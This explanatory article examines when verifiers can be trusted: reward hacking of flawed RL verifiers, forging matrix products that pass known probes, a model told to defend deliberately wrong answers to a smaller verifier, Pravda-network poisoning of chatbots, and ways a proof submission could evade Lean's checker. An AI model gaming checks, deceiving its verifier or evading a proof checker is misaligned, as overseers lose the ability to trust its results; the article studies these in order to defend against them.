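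The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against the exact verifier and seven kinds of degraded verifier. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where a table cell has two values, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier used for training | True score afterwards | Steps with no learning signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
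| Checks for the relevant features but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 0 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Uses a list with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
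| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 | 26 |

The second and third verifiers never penalise extra features, so the model learned to cite more of them. In one run with the second verifier, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Checking only the decision failed because almost every answer soon earned the full reward, which left the model with nothing more to learn from, as with unanimous majority votes.

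Random noise did about as much damage as these exploitable flaws, but the noise was heavy. The verifiers misread each of ten features 15% of the time, which affects about 80% of explanations. The noisy verifiers gave scores below the true ones, so a developer had a reason to worry, whereas the exploited verifiers gave near-perfect scores.

A verifier can score answers too high or too low without doing harm, as long as it ranks them correctly. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that checked only the decision did so 50.4% of the time, the second verifier 20.8%, and the one that confused similar features 3.0%. After controlling for ranking error and for steps with no learning signal, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. The language model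 judge initially scored explanations too high but made few ranking errors, and it did no measurable harm in its single run.

We can be more confident in the direction of these results than in their size. In all ten runs on a second implementation, the verifier that checked whether the features were enough did worse than the exact one, clearly so in seven. But the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the tested explanations accounted for the difference. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

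The learned behaviour also carried over to explanations of real access policies. Citing nearly every feature happened to raise the combined score there, so the model that cited too many features scored highest, and anyone choosing a model by that score would have picked the damaged one.

### Learning from a cheap verifier's rejections

Similar problems arise when a cheap model answers most questions and passes difficult ones to an expensive model. Rajput and colleagues studied a version in which a verifier accepts or rejects each of the cheap model's answers, and a teacher model replaces the rejected ones. The replacements can then be used to train the cheap model, so that it improves and relies on the teacher less often.

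Training does not directly correct wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose the model being trained is wrong on 20% of questions and the verifier accepts 40% of those errors. Training can directly correct the rejected errors, which occur on 12% of questions. The other 8% improve only if what the model learns elsewhere carries over.

Training on the corrections made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worse at answering GSM8K questions. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, checked the answers without seeing the answer key. Over the rounds of training, the true error rate of the answers delivered to users ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. The true error rate for an untrained copy stayed near 13%. The training failed with every teacher the researchers tried and eventually broke the model's answer format.

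The false acceptances hid this decline, but they may not have caused it. Rajput and colleagues attribute the collapse to training on the hardest examples, written in another model's style. The answer key required an exact match, so it may have rejected correct answers that were badly formatted and exaggerated the hidden errors. Each training result comes from a single run.

On hard MATH problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the verifier cut the false acceptance rate from 42% to about 5%, but GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers. Rajput and colleagues conclude that these rejections cancel the saving from using a cheap model to answer. However, the cheap model's own errors account for most of the rejections. It was wrong on 39% of the problems, so even a perfect verifier would have rejected nearly as many answers.

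Rajput and colleagues never obtained a loop that improved a real model, and they tested self-training, in which a model learns from its own accepted answers as well as from corrections, only in a simulation. A simple classifier stood in for the cheap model, and the verifier accepted everything in one region of the inputs. Without training, 33.4% of the delivered answers were wrong. Training on corrections alone reduced this to 24.9%, but self-training reduced it only to 29.6%, because some of the accepted answers were wrong but labelled as correct. The researchers had thought self-training might raise the error rate above its starting point, but it did not. With either kind of training, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed below 5%.

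Using four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered the simulated error rate from about 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of the answers against the truth lowered it only to 22%, because most of the checked answers were outside the blind spot.

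## Hostile producers and compromised sources

Training can exploit a verifier's weak points without anyone intending it, but an attacker looks for them on purpose. A hostile producer builds a wrong output that an otherwise sound check will accept. An attacker can also corrupt the reference, so that even a perfect check confirms a falsehood. Unpredictable checks are a good defence against a hostile producer, but they don't help when the reference is false.

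### A random test of a matrix product

Suppose someone claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. A verifier could check this by multiplying A and B again, but the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test, from 1977, takes only about 3n². The verifier picks a probe, a vector x whose entries are random 0s and 1s, and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For n = 1,000, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

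For example, let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and let B have rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The product AB has rows (4, 7) and (3, 4), but the producer claims that it is C, with rows (3, 8) and (3, 4). The error matrix D = AB − C then has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). There are four possible probes.

| Probe x | A(Bx) | Cx | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 1) | (11, 7) | (11, 7) | Accept |
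| (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (3, 3) | Reject |
| (0, 1) | (7, 4) | (8, 4) | Reject |

The probe (1, 1) misses the error because it adds the two columns of D, and the 1 and −1 cancel. The probe (1, 0) finds it. Each probe is equally likely, so a random one misses the error half the time.

A wrong product of any size passes a random probe with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row j and column k. If the other entries of the probe x stay fixed, changing the k-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dx by a nonzero amount. Dx can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, and the verifier chooses between them at random. Twenty independent probes all miss the error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

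A correct product always passes Freivalds' check in exact arithmetic, so twenty passes have a likelihood ratio of at least a million. Freivalds' bound holds for each wrong product, including one an attacker designed, whereas a language model's measured false acceptance rate is only an average over some generator's errors.

### When the producer knows the probe

The guarantee requires the producer to fix C before learning the probe. A producer who knows that the verifier will use (1, 1) can add a million to one entry of C and subtract a million from the entry beside it, and the result will still pass the test. Twenty probes don't help if the producer knows them all and the matrices have more than twenty columns. Each row of the error matrix then has to satisfy only twenty linear equations in more than twenty unknowns, and such equations always have a nonzero solution, which the producer can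 scale up to any size.

In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) designed records of hardware benchmarks that readers could check without the original machine. Each record includes a seed, the number from which a program generates the probes. Fixing the seed in advance lets readers repeat the check, but it also lets a dishonest producer prepare for it. Alpay and Başaran tried this attack on a graphics processor.

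Hardware rounds its results, so their test accepts small differences between A(Bx) and Cx. They changed a correct product by 50% of its overall size, choosing a change that the known probes would miss. The relative difference between A(Bx) and Cx was only 0.000236, within the tolerance for rounding, so the test accepted the altered product.

They then computed the probe from a hash of the claimed output. A hash function turns data into a number that changes unpredictably when any part of the data changes, so a producer who adjusts the output to suit one probe gets a different probe. With the new probe, the same half-wrong product gave a difference of 0.636, and the check rejected it. The method, known as a Fiat–Shamir challenge, uses no secret, so readers can still repeat the check.

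If the verifier computes its probes from a hash of the output, the producer can compute the hash too and keep trying wrong products until one passes. This would take about a million attempts with twenty 0/1 probes, which may be practical for small matrices, and about a trillion with forty. The verifier therefore needs more probes when it computes them from the output than when it draws them privately after receiving the output.

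The tolerance for rounding also lets a producer who can't predict the probe hide small errors. Alpay and Başaran found that such an error could be 0.1% of the output at 16-bit precision and 0.5% at 8-bit precision.

Comparing several devices is a weaker defence. It exposed the attack when one device held the true product and another held the corrupted one. But when the researchers gave the same corrupted product to four identical devices, all four passed the known probe and agreed exactly. Probes computed from the outputs detected the corruption in all four.

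### Checking an argument with unpredictable questions

An interactive proof extends this idea to a dialogue in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover about a claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which a person could check a language model's claim this way.

Let q be an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let c be a lower limit on the probability that the person carries it out correctly. If we assume the worst, that a botched check always passes, a false claim passes one check with probability at most

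1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these limits over the passed checks falls to a chosen level, such as 5%. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most 5%, however the model adapts its answers. For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. A person who does each check correctly 90% of the time has a limit of 0.55 per check and needs six passes, while a perfect verifier needs five.

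Their example of a conference schedule is less encouraging. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, such as that two overlapping sessions don't share a speaker. If the reviewer checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a single conflict fails with probability 1/100. If the reviewer is 90% reliable, it takes 332 passed checks to reduce the chance that such a schedule passes them all to 5%. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the model's answers, the number rises to 1,663, because follow-ups aren't guaranteed any chance of finding a conflict. Over so many checks, the reviewer could easily reject a correct schedule by mistake. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

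The difference comes from how widely an error spreads. A single wrong entry in a matrix product affects half of all probes, but a single conflict in a schedule may affect only one requirement in a hundred. Ordinary arguments tend to be like the schedule, since one false step can ruin a proof whose other steps are all sound.

Several conditions carry over to arguments:

- The claim has a definite truth value and stays the same throughout the review. If the model revises its answer, a new review has to begin.
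- The verifier sets the standard for acceptance in advance.
- At least some of the checks have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. Random choice from a complete list of requirements provides this if the model can't influence the list or predict the choice.

If these hold and the person's reliability has a known lower limit, the protection against false claims doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

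The values of q and c are harder to carry over. Zhang and colleagues give no method for finding them in a free-form dialogue, where nobody has a complete list of the ways an argument could fail. A person's average success rate can't replace c, because a hostile model may present accurate information in a form that is hard to check. The guarantees also don't cover matters of taste or contested judgements.

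### Deliberately wrong arguments

Without such guarantees, researchers can still measure how often a particular verifier is persuaded to accept a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 GPQA questions to a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). In another test, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to maintain a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), but the increase could be due to chance.

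Haiku accepted a larger share of honest mistakes than of deliberate errors. When Sonnet tried to answer the same questions correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers (14.9%) without any change. The comparison is uneven, as it was with Gemma's trivia answers, because the honest mistakes were probably mostly on hard questions, while the deliberate errors also covered easy ones.

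On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 134 of 417 wrong first answers (32%) and 24 of 96 correct ones (25%), so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. The deception tests cover only two sets of instructions, and another attacker might succeed more often.

### Planted web sources

Even a perfect check of an output depends on the inputs it uses. If somebody replaces B with another matrix before Freivalds' test of AB = C begins, C can be the exact product of A and the wrong matrix, and every probe will accept it. Chatbots that search the web have the same weakness because they rely on pages that anyone can publish. They can accurately report what a page says and still repeat a falsehood.

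The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material, is a well-documented case. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

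The audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard tested every chatbot on each story with three styles of prompt, which it calls innocent, leading and malign. Going by the percentages in the AI Incident Database, 151 of the 450 responses repeated the false story, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

One prompt in an audit of ten chatbots was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the chatbots repeated the false claim, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. Gizmodo reports that seven cited specific Pravda articles during the audit.

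In an earlier NewsGuard audit, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, Sadeghi (2024) tested generative AI models on 19 false stories linked to 167 websites that posed as local news outlets and used AI-generated content. Of 570 responses, 152 repeated a story outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, for a total of 32%.

### A much lower estimate

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported far fewer false answers. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only 4 of those 34 used the site to support the claim.

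The researchers attribute the Pravda citations mainly to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. Broad questions, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", never led to a Pravda citation. The citations came from narrow questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites, such as those about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

The false answers and the citations of Pravda sites came mostly from different chatbots. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 citations, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. Gemini could have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or guessed. Counting citations therefore doesn't measure how much the Pravda network influenced the answers.

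It is hard to say how much of the gap between 33% and 5% reflects a real difference in the chatbots. The two audits used different chatbots and prompts, and Alyukov and colleagues note that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also say that NewsGuard's count included some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

The study's design may give a low figure. Three of the 13 questions concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Another five came from NewsGuard's report, so developers may already have corrected those answers. Because each chatbot answered the same 13 questions eight times, the 416 responses contain less information than responses to 416 different questions would. The researchers call the study preliminary.

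An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes an informal retest in November 2025, which its author calls anecdotal. ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of the false claims from NewsGuard's tests. All these results are from 2024 and 2025, so we can't treat any of them as a rate for current chatbots.

The dispute is partly about whether the network deliberately targets chatbots, a practice known as LLM grooming. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, whose authors coined the term, refers only to a "potential intent". Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network aims at data voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the topic.

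Planting and data voids can work together. Lawfare describes how repeated copies of a false story can fill a data void, and how AI systems then reinforce the story. Whatever the publisher intended, someone checking an answer is most at risk on obscure questions, where false pages have little competition.

### Many pages from one origin

The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on "seemingly independent websites", according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors cited these sites, which further obscured the material's origin. It also reports that ChatGPT and Gemini included the network's content in answers without disclosing its links to Russia.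 A user might therefore find the same claim in a chatbot's answer, on Wikipedia and on several news sites, all of which took it from one official's statement.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a careful news site is four times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. If five such sites investigate independently and all publish it, the odds rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If only the first site investigates and the other four copy it automatically, the odds are 4 to 1, because the copies add no evidence. If the first site is a propaganda outlet that would have published the claim either way, and the other four copy it, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

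A second site that repeats a claim adds evidence only if it would have been less likely to publish the claim had the claim been false. A newspaper that interviews another witness before repeating a story meets this condition, while a site that translates every item it receives does not.

### How many hostile sources a majority can tolerate

Freivalds' test checks a claimed matrix product against the matrices A and B, so it can reject the product even when four identical witnesses support it. A verifier has to compare sources to check whether a president banned a social network, because no such calculation can show it.

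A majority vote among 2f + 1 sources gives the right answer if at most f are hostile and the rest are correct, because at least f + 1 sources then give the right answer. A vote among three sources can tolerate one hostile source, and a vote among five can tolerate two. With only 2f sources, the vote could be tied.

The voting rule has to count separate origins instead of pages. If it counts pages, 150 hostile websites can outvote 149 correct ones. If one organisation is known to control all 150, they count as a single hostile source, and two correct sources can outvote them.

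The assumption that the remaining sources are correct is a strong one. In a data void, most of them may not cover the topic. If a user consults five sources, of which two are hostile and only one of the other three covers the question, the false claim wins by two votes to one.

Honest sources also make mistakes. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the hostile sources support any wrong answer that an honest source gives.

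| Sources | Hostile sources | Honest sources that must be right | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | at least 3 of 4 | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | at least 4 of 6 | 98% |

With exactly 2f + 1 sources, every honest source has to be right for the vote to be right, so the vote is less reliable than a single honest source. More honest sources make up for this only if their errors are at least partly independent.

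The verifier also has to assume a value for f, usually without knowing which sources are hostile. An attacker who learns which 2f + 1 sources the verifier consults can defeat the vote by taking control of f + 1 of them.

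## Proof checkers and the statements they check

For many claims, a reader can do little better than compare sources, but a mathematical claim can come with a proof. A valid proof establishes the claim no matter who wrote it. Long proofs are hard to check by eye, so some mathematicians write them in a formal language, such as the widely used Lean, that a program can check. Mathematicians call this kind of program a proof assistant.

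### What the kernel checks

A Lean file contains a formal statement and a proof. For the product 59 × 56, both fit on one line:

`theorem crates : 59 * 56 = 3304 := rfl`

The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, which means that the two sides are equal by calculation. A small program called the kernel does the calculation and accepts the proof. If the right-hand side were 3204, the kernel would reject the proof.

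Proofs of harder theorems may have many thousands of steps, each of which applies a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. The kernel works out what each step establishes and whether the steps together prove the stated theorem. Mathematicians and language models usually write these proofs with tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps. A faulty tactic or an error by a model can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

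A kernel's errors have little in common with a language model's. A kernel only applies a fixed list of rules and learns nothing from text, so it can accept an invalid proof only if its programmers made a mistake in those rules. A model that drops a minus sign is very unlikely to do so exactly where a bug would make the kernel accept the error. A proof that the kernel accepts is therefore extremely strong evidence that the formal statement is true.

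That reasoning applies to honest mistakes. A system that gets credit for every accepted proof might find ways around the kernel, as models in training find weak points in other verifiers. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that guards against this with Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compares each submission with a trusted copy of the statement.

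| What a submission might do | Defence |
|---|---|
| Assume the conjecture as an axiom, or leave a gap in the proof | Allow only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | Require a statement identical to the trusted copy |
| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Require identical definitions for everything in the statement |
| Switch off the kernel while the file compiles | Run the whole proof through the kernel again |
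| Run code during compilation to change the verdict | Compile in a sandbox and compute the verdict outside it |

Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. They also have to trust the axioms, the definitions in Lean's mathematical library (Mathlib), and the translation of the original question into a formal statement. If a question about 59 crates of 65 eggs is mistranslated as 59 × 56, the kernel will still accept the proof about 59 × 56. Yin argues that when a language model writes the statement, a proof checker only moves the place where errors can go unnoticed from the proof to the statement.

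### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. One night in late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave several of the open ones to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. He recalls in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he woke up to an email saying that Aristotle had solved problem 124.

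The problem starts with a finite set of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The set 3, 4, 7 qualifies, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the version that Aristotle proved, we list the powers of each number, starting with 1:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once.

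A short argument shows that it is. Take the entries in order of size. The three 1s give every number up to 3. Adding the entry 3 extends the range to 6, adding 4 extends it to 10, and adding 7 extends it to 17. A new entry x leaves no gap if the earlier entries add up to at least x − 1.

The entries taken so far always add up to at least x − 1. Those in the list for d add up to (y − 1)/(d − 1), where y is the next entry in that list. Since y is at least x, this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the lists is at least x − 1.

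In the harder version, the lists start at a higher power, so the 1s are missing and the short argument can't begin. If the lists start at 3, 4 and 7, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 can't be written as sums. The question is whether such gaps eventually stop. This version also requires that the numbers d have no common factor. The set 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 satisfies the condition on the fractions, but without the 1s, every sum is a multiple of 3.

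Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in its library of formal conjectures, now lists the two versions as separate theorems. Their formal statements are almost the same, but the harder one requires a starting power other than zero and adds the condition on common factors.

On 30 November, Nguyễn announced the proof on the Lean community's discussion forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm first that the statement was right. Less than three hours later, Bloom wrote that the proof was correct but that Aristotle had solved the easier of the two versions of the question Erdős had asked.

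The harder version comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996). Erdős restated the problem with different conditions in two 1997 collections. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. Erdős may instead have meant the easier version and overlooked its short solution, which the 1996 paper doesn't mention.

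The mismatch therefore probably began with Erdős, not with the translation into Lean. The formal statement and the 1997 text both express the easier question, so comparing them would not have revealed the mismatch, and finding it took someone who knew the earlier paper.

Aristotle's proof still answered a question that Erdős had listed as open. Alexeev admired the proof's simplicity, while Bloom put the question at the level of a competition problem and doubted that anybody had seriously tried to solve it before. The proof also led to a correction of the problem on Bloom's website. The harder version appeared to still be open when Alexeev wrote his account.

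The solution to Problem 728 has a stronger claim to being complete. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan then translated into ordinary mathematics.

### Errors in formal statements

Alexeev found many formal statements that didn't match their intended meaning, including some with reversed inequalities or forgotten zero cases. The statement for problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this slip and on a Mathlib convention that gives values to expressions mathematicians leave undefined. For example, 1 divided by 0 is 0 in Mathlib.

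The original conjecture in problem 56 left out a condition that mathematicians had taken for granted. Two mathematicians disproved the conjecture in 1994 with a counterexample in which one parameter was 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their work, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample, with parameters as small as 2, that the missing condition would have ruled out. Alexeev added the condition and eventually formalised the 1994 proof, but made an off-by-one error along the way.

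He writes that such errors were "more frequent than I had expected" but gives no rate. Adamczewski and Bloom used an automated pipeline to translate 18 of their conjectures into Lean, and Bloom then reviewed every translation. They don't report how many he had to correct. Unlike a few striking cases, a count of corrections by expert reviewers across many statements would show how often a model mistranslates mathematics.

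In an earlier search, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It settled nine statements, covering seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. The answer to a fifth depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under a second, but the question remained open under a third. For the last two problems, the agent settled some of the parts or only a variant.

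A search like this tends to settle faulty statements at a higher rate than faithful ones, because a mistake often makes an open problem easy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements of open problems are faulty, and a system settles 20% of the faulty ones and 2% of the faithful ones. It then settles 10 faulty statements and 19 faithful ones, so about a third of its results don't address the intended problem, even though 95% of the statements were faithful and the kernel checked every proof correctly.

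The same tendency makes a proof-writing system useful for detecting bad statements. If it settles a famous open problem in a few lines, or refutes it with tiny numbers, the statement probably contains an error. Anyone can check a small counterexample without relying on the model to assess the translation. This method misses errors that leave the problem about as hard as before, such as a slightly weaker bound.

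### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof in Lean may not be the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, an incorrect proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1

The incorrect proof factorised the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, but the true value is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and the kernel accepted this proof, but a user would be wrong to take that as confirmation of the original argument.

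They found similar differences in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous prize problem is to determine whether their solutions in three dimensions can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper claiming that they can, together with a Lean formalisation. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. An estimate involving pressure also differs, and the Lean code proves its version by a substantially different argument.

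Bastounis and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That explanation is reasonable, but if it is right, the Lean code doesn't check the individual steps in the paper. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma still has to verify it by hand.

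GPT-6 Astra also helped with the detection, locating the extra derivative in the Lean code in under four minutes. However, the prompt named the lemma and said that the researchers were concerned about its translation, which made the task much easier than finding an unknown mismatch in a long paper. A single success also doesn't show how often the model would miss a mismatch or report one that isn't there. The researchers worked through the code themselves too, so their finding doesn't depend on the model's answer.

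They also argue, using computability theory, that translating arbitrary mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. No program can therefore translate every possible text perfectly, but a particular one-line statement may still be easy to translate and check.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

These distinctions soon mattered for a much larger body of work, the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which are grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

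Corrections began the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts after a sign error was found in a proof, and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the collection, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because readers had had only a day to look for errors. The report doesn't say whether any of the 17 had a Lean version.

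About 42% of the main results had a formalisation at that point. For these, a reader can largely rely on the kernel for the truth of the formal theorem, but still has to check that the theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. The written argument may also differ from the Lean proof, as it did for Navier–Stokes. For the other 58%, a sign error anywhere in the argument could make the result false, and a person has to find it.

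There had been little independent checking when the first reports appeared. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to release the manuscripts, but *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the panel had not endorsed the findings. The study by Bastounis and colleagues independently checks the earlier Navier–Stokes proof in detail, but does not cover these manuscripts.

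OpenAI has described its role in different ways. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, OpenAI said that its staff had helped to formalise the proofs and that it took responsibility for their correctness. Staff can plausibly compare ten statements with their formal versions, but much of that work may fall to readers when there are hundreds.

By late October, Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI was also claiming that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics. Outsiders couldn't check the claim because the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. The related prize problem also involves a property called the mass gap, so readers will need to check exactly what the theorem states as well as whether its proof is valid.

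### When a statement is easy to check

Supporters of formal proof can accept all these examples and still argue that this method leaves people much less to check. Buzzard, writing on the blog that published Alexeev's account, points out that one invented step is enough to break a mathematical argument, and that language models write such steps convincingly. With Lean, people only have to check that the statement being proved means what it should.

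A rough calculation shows how much a proof checker can help. If each step of a 1,000-step proof is independently right with probability 0.999, the chance that all the steps are right is only about 37%. If the formal statement involves ten choices, such as a condition or the direction of an inequality, and each is independently right with probability 0.99, the chance that the whole statement is right is about 90%. The checker's kernel removes nearly all the doubt about the proof, but it doesn't reduce the 10% chance that the statement is wrong. A specialist can reduce that chance by reading a few lines, while finding one bad step among a thousand could take weeks.

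The statement of problem 124 is about as easy to check as a formal statement can be. It uses whole numbers, powers and sums, whose Mathlib definitions many people have used, and a reader can try it on small cases, such as the set 3, 4, 7. But the two versions differ only in one starting power and one extra condition, so a reader has to know which one is intended.

Checking a statement is much harder when it relies on long definitions that few people have used. Buzzard noted in November 2025 that Mathlib did not yet have the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another prize problem. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal, and Mathlib had a definition for neither. A system that proves such a theorem may first have to write the definitions, and an error in any definition changes the theorem's meaning. *Accelerating mathematics*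 explains that few people can write definitions for modern research, because they have to be experts in both the subject and the proof assistant's language. Checking a model's definitions would require the same people.

A short statement can also be harder to settle when the original question is vague. For several Erdős problems, Bloom had to choose the question he thought best captured the spirit of the problem. Another mathematician could choose differently without either of them misreading Lean. Similarly, a kernel could verify that a program does exactly what its specification requires when that specification is based on a misreading of the request.

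The work also grows if a reader needs more than the main theorem. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 by proving that a certain function exists. Adamczewski and Bloom think its argument also shows how fast such a function can grow, but the formal theorem doesn't include the growth rate. Anyone who wants to rely on it has to read the argument or formalise the stronger claim. Checking every lemma in a long paper this way means comparing hundreds of formal statements with the text, which could take nearly as much work as reading the proof.

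## Measuring whether a verifier can be trusted

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's models also made the ratings behind these figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as an index that the public can use to follow how far AI is building the next version of itself. There is no answer key for who really led each piece of work, so the value of the index depends on how often the ratings are wrong.

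According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the ratings draw on internal records, such as Slack messages, and use a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved AI at AL3 or above and none reached AL5, so more than 64% was at AL3. A small change in where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4 could therefore change the headline figure considerably.

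Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveats that the field lacks standard methods for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Neither article gives an error rate for the ratings or compares them with human ratings.

### Errors in the level and in the trend

Let p be the true share of work at AL4, t the share of that work that the raters recognise as AL4, and f the share of other work that they wrongly rate as AL4. The published figure is then

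reading = f + (t − f)·p

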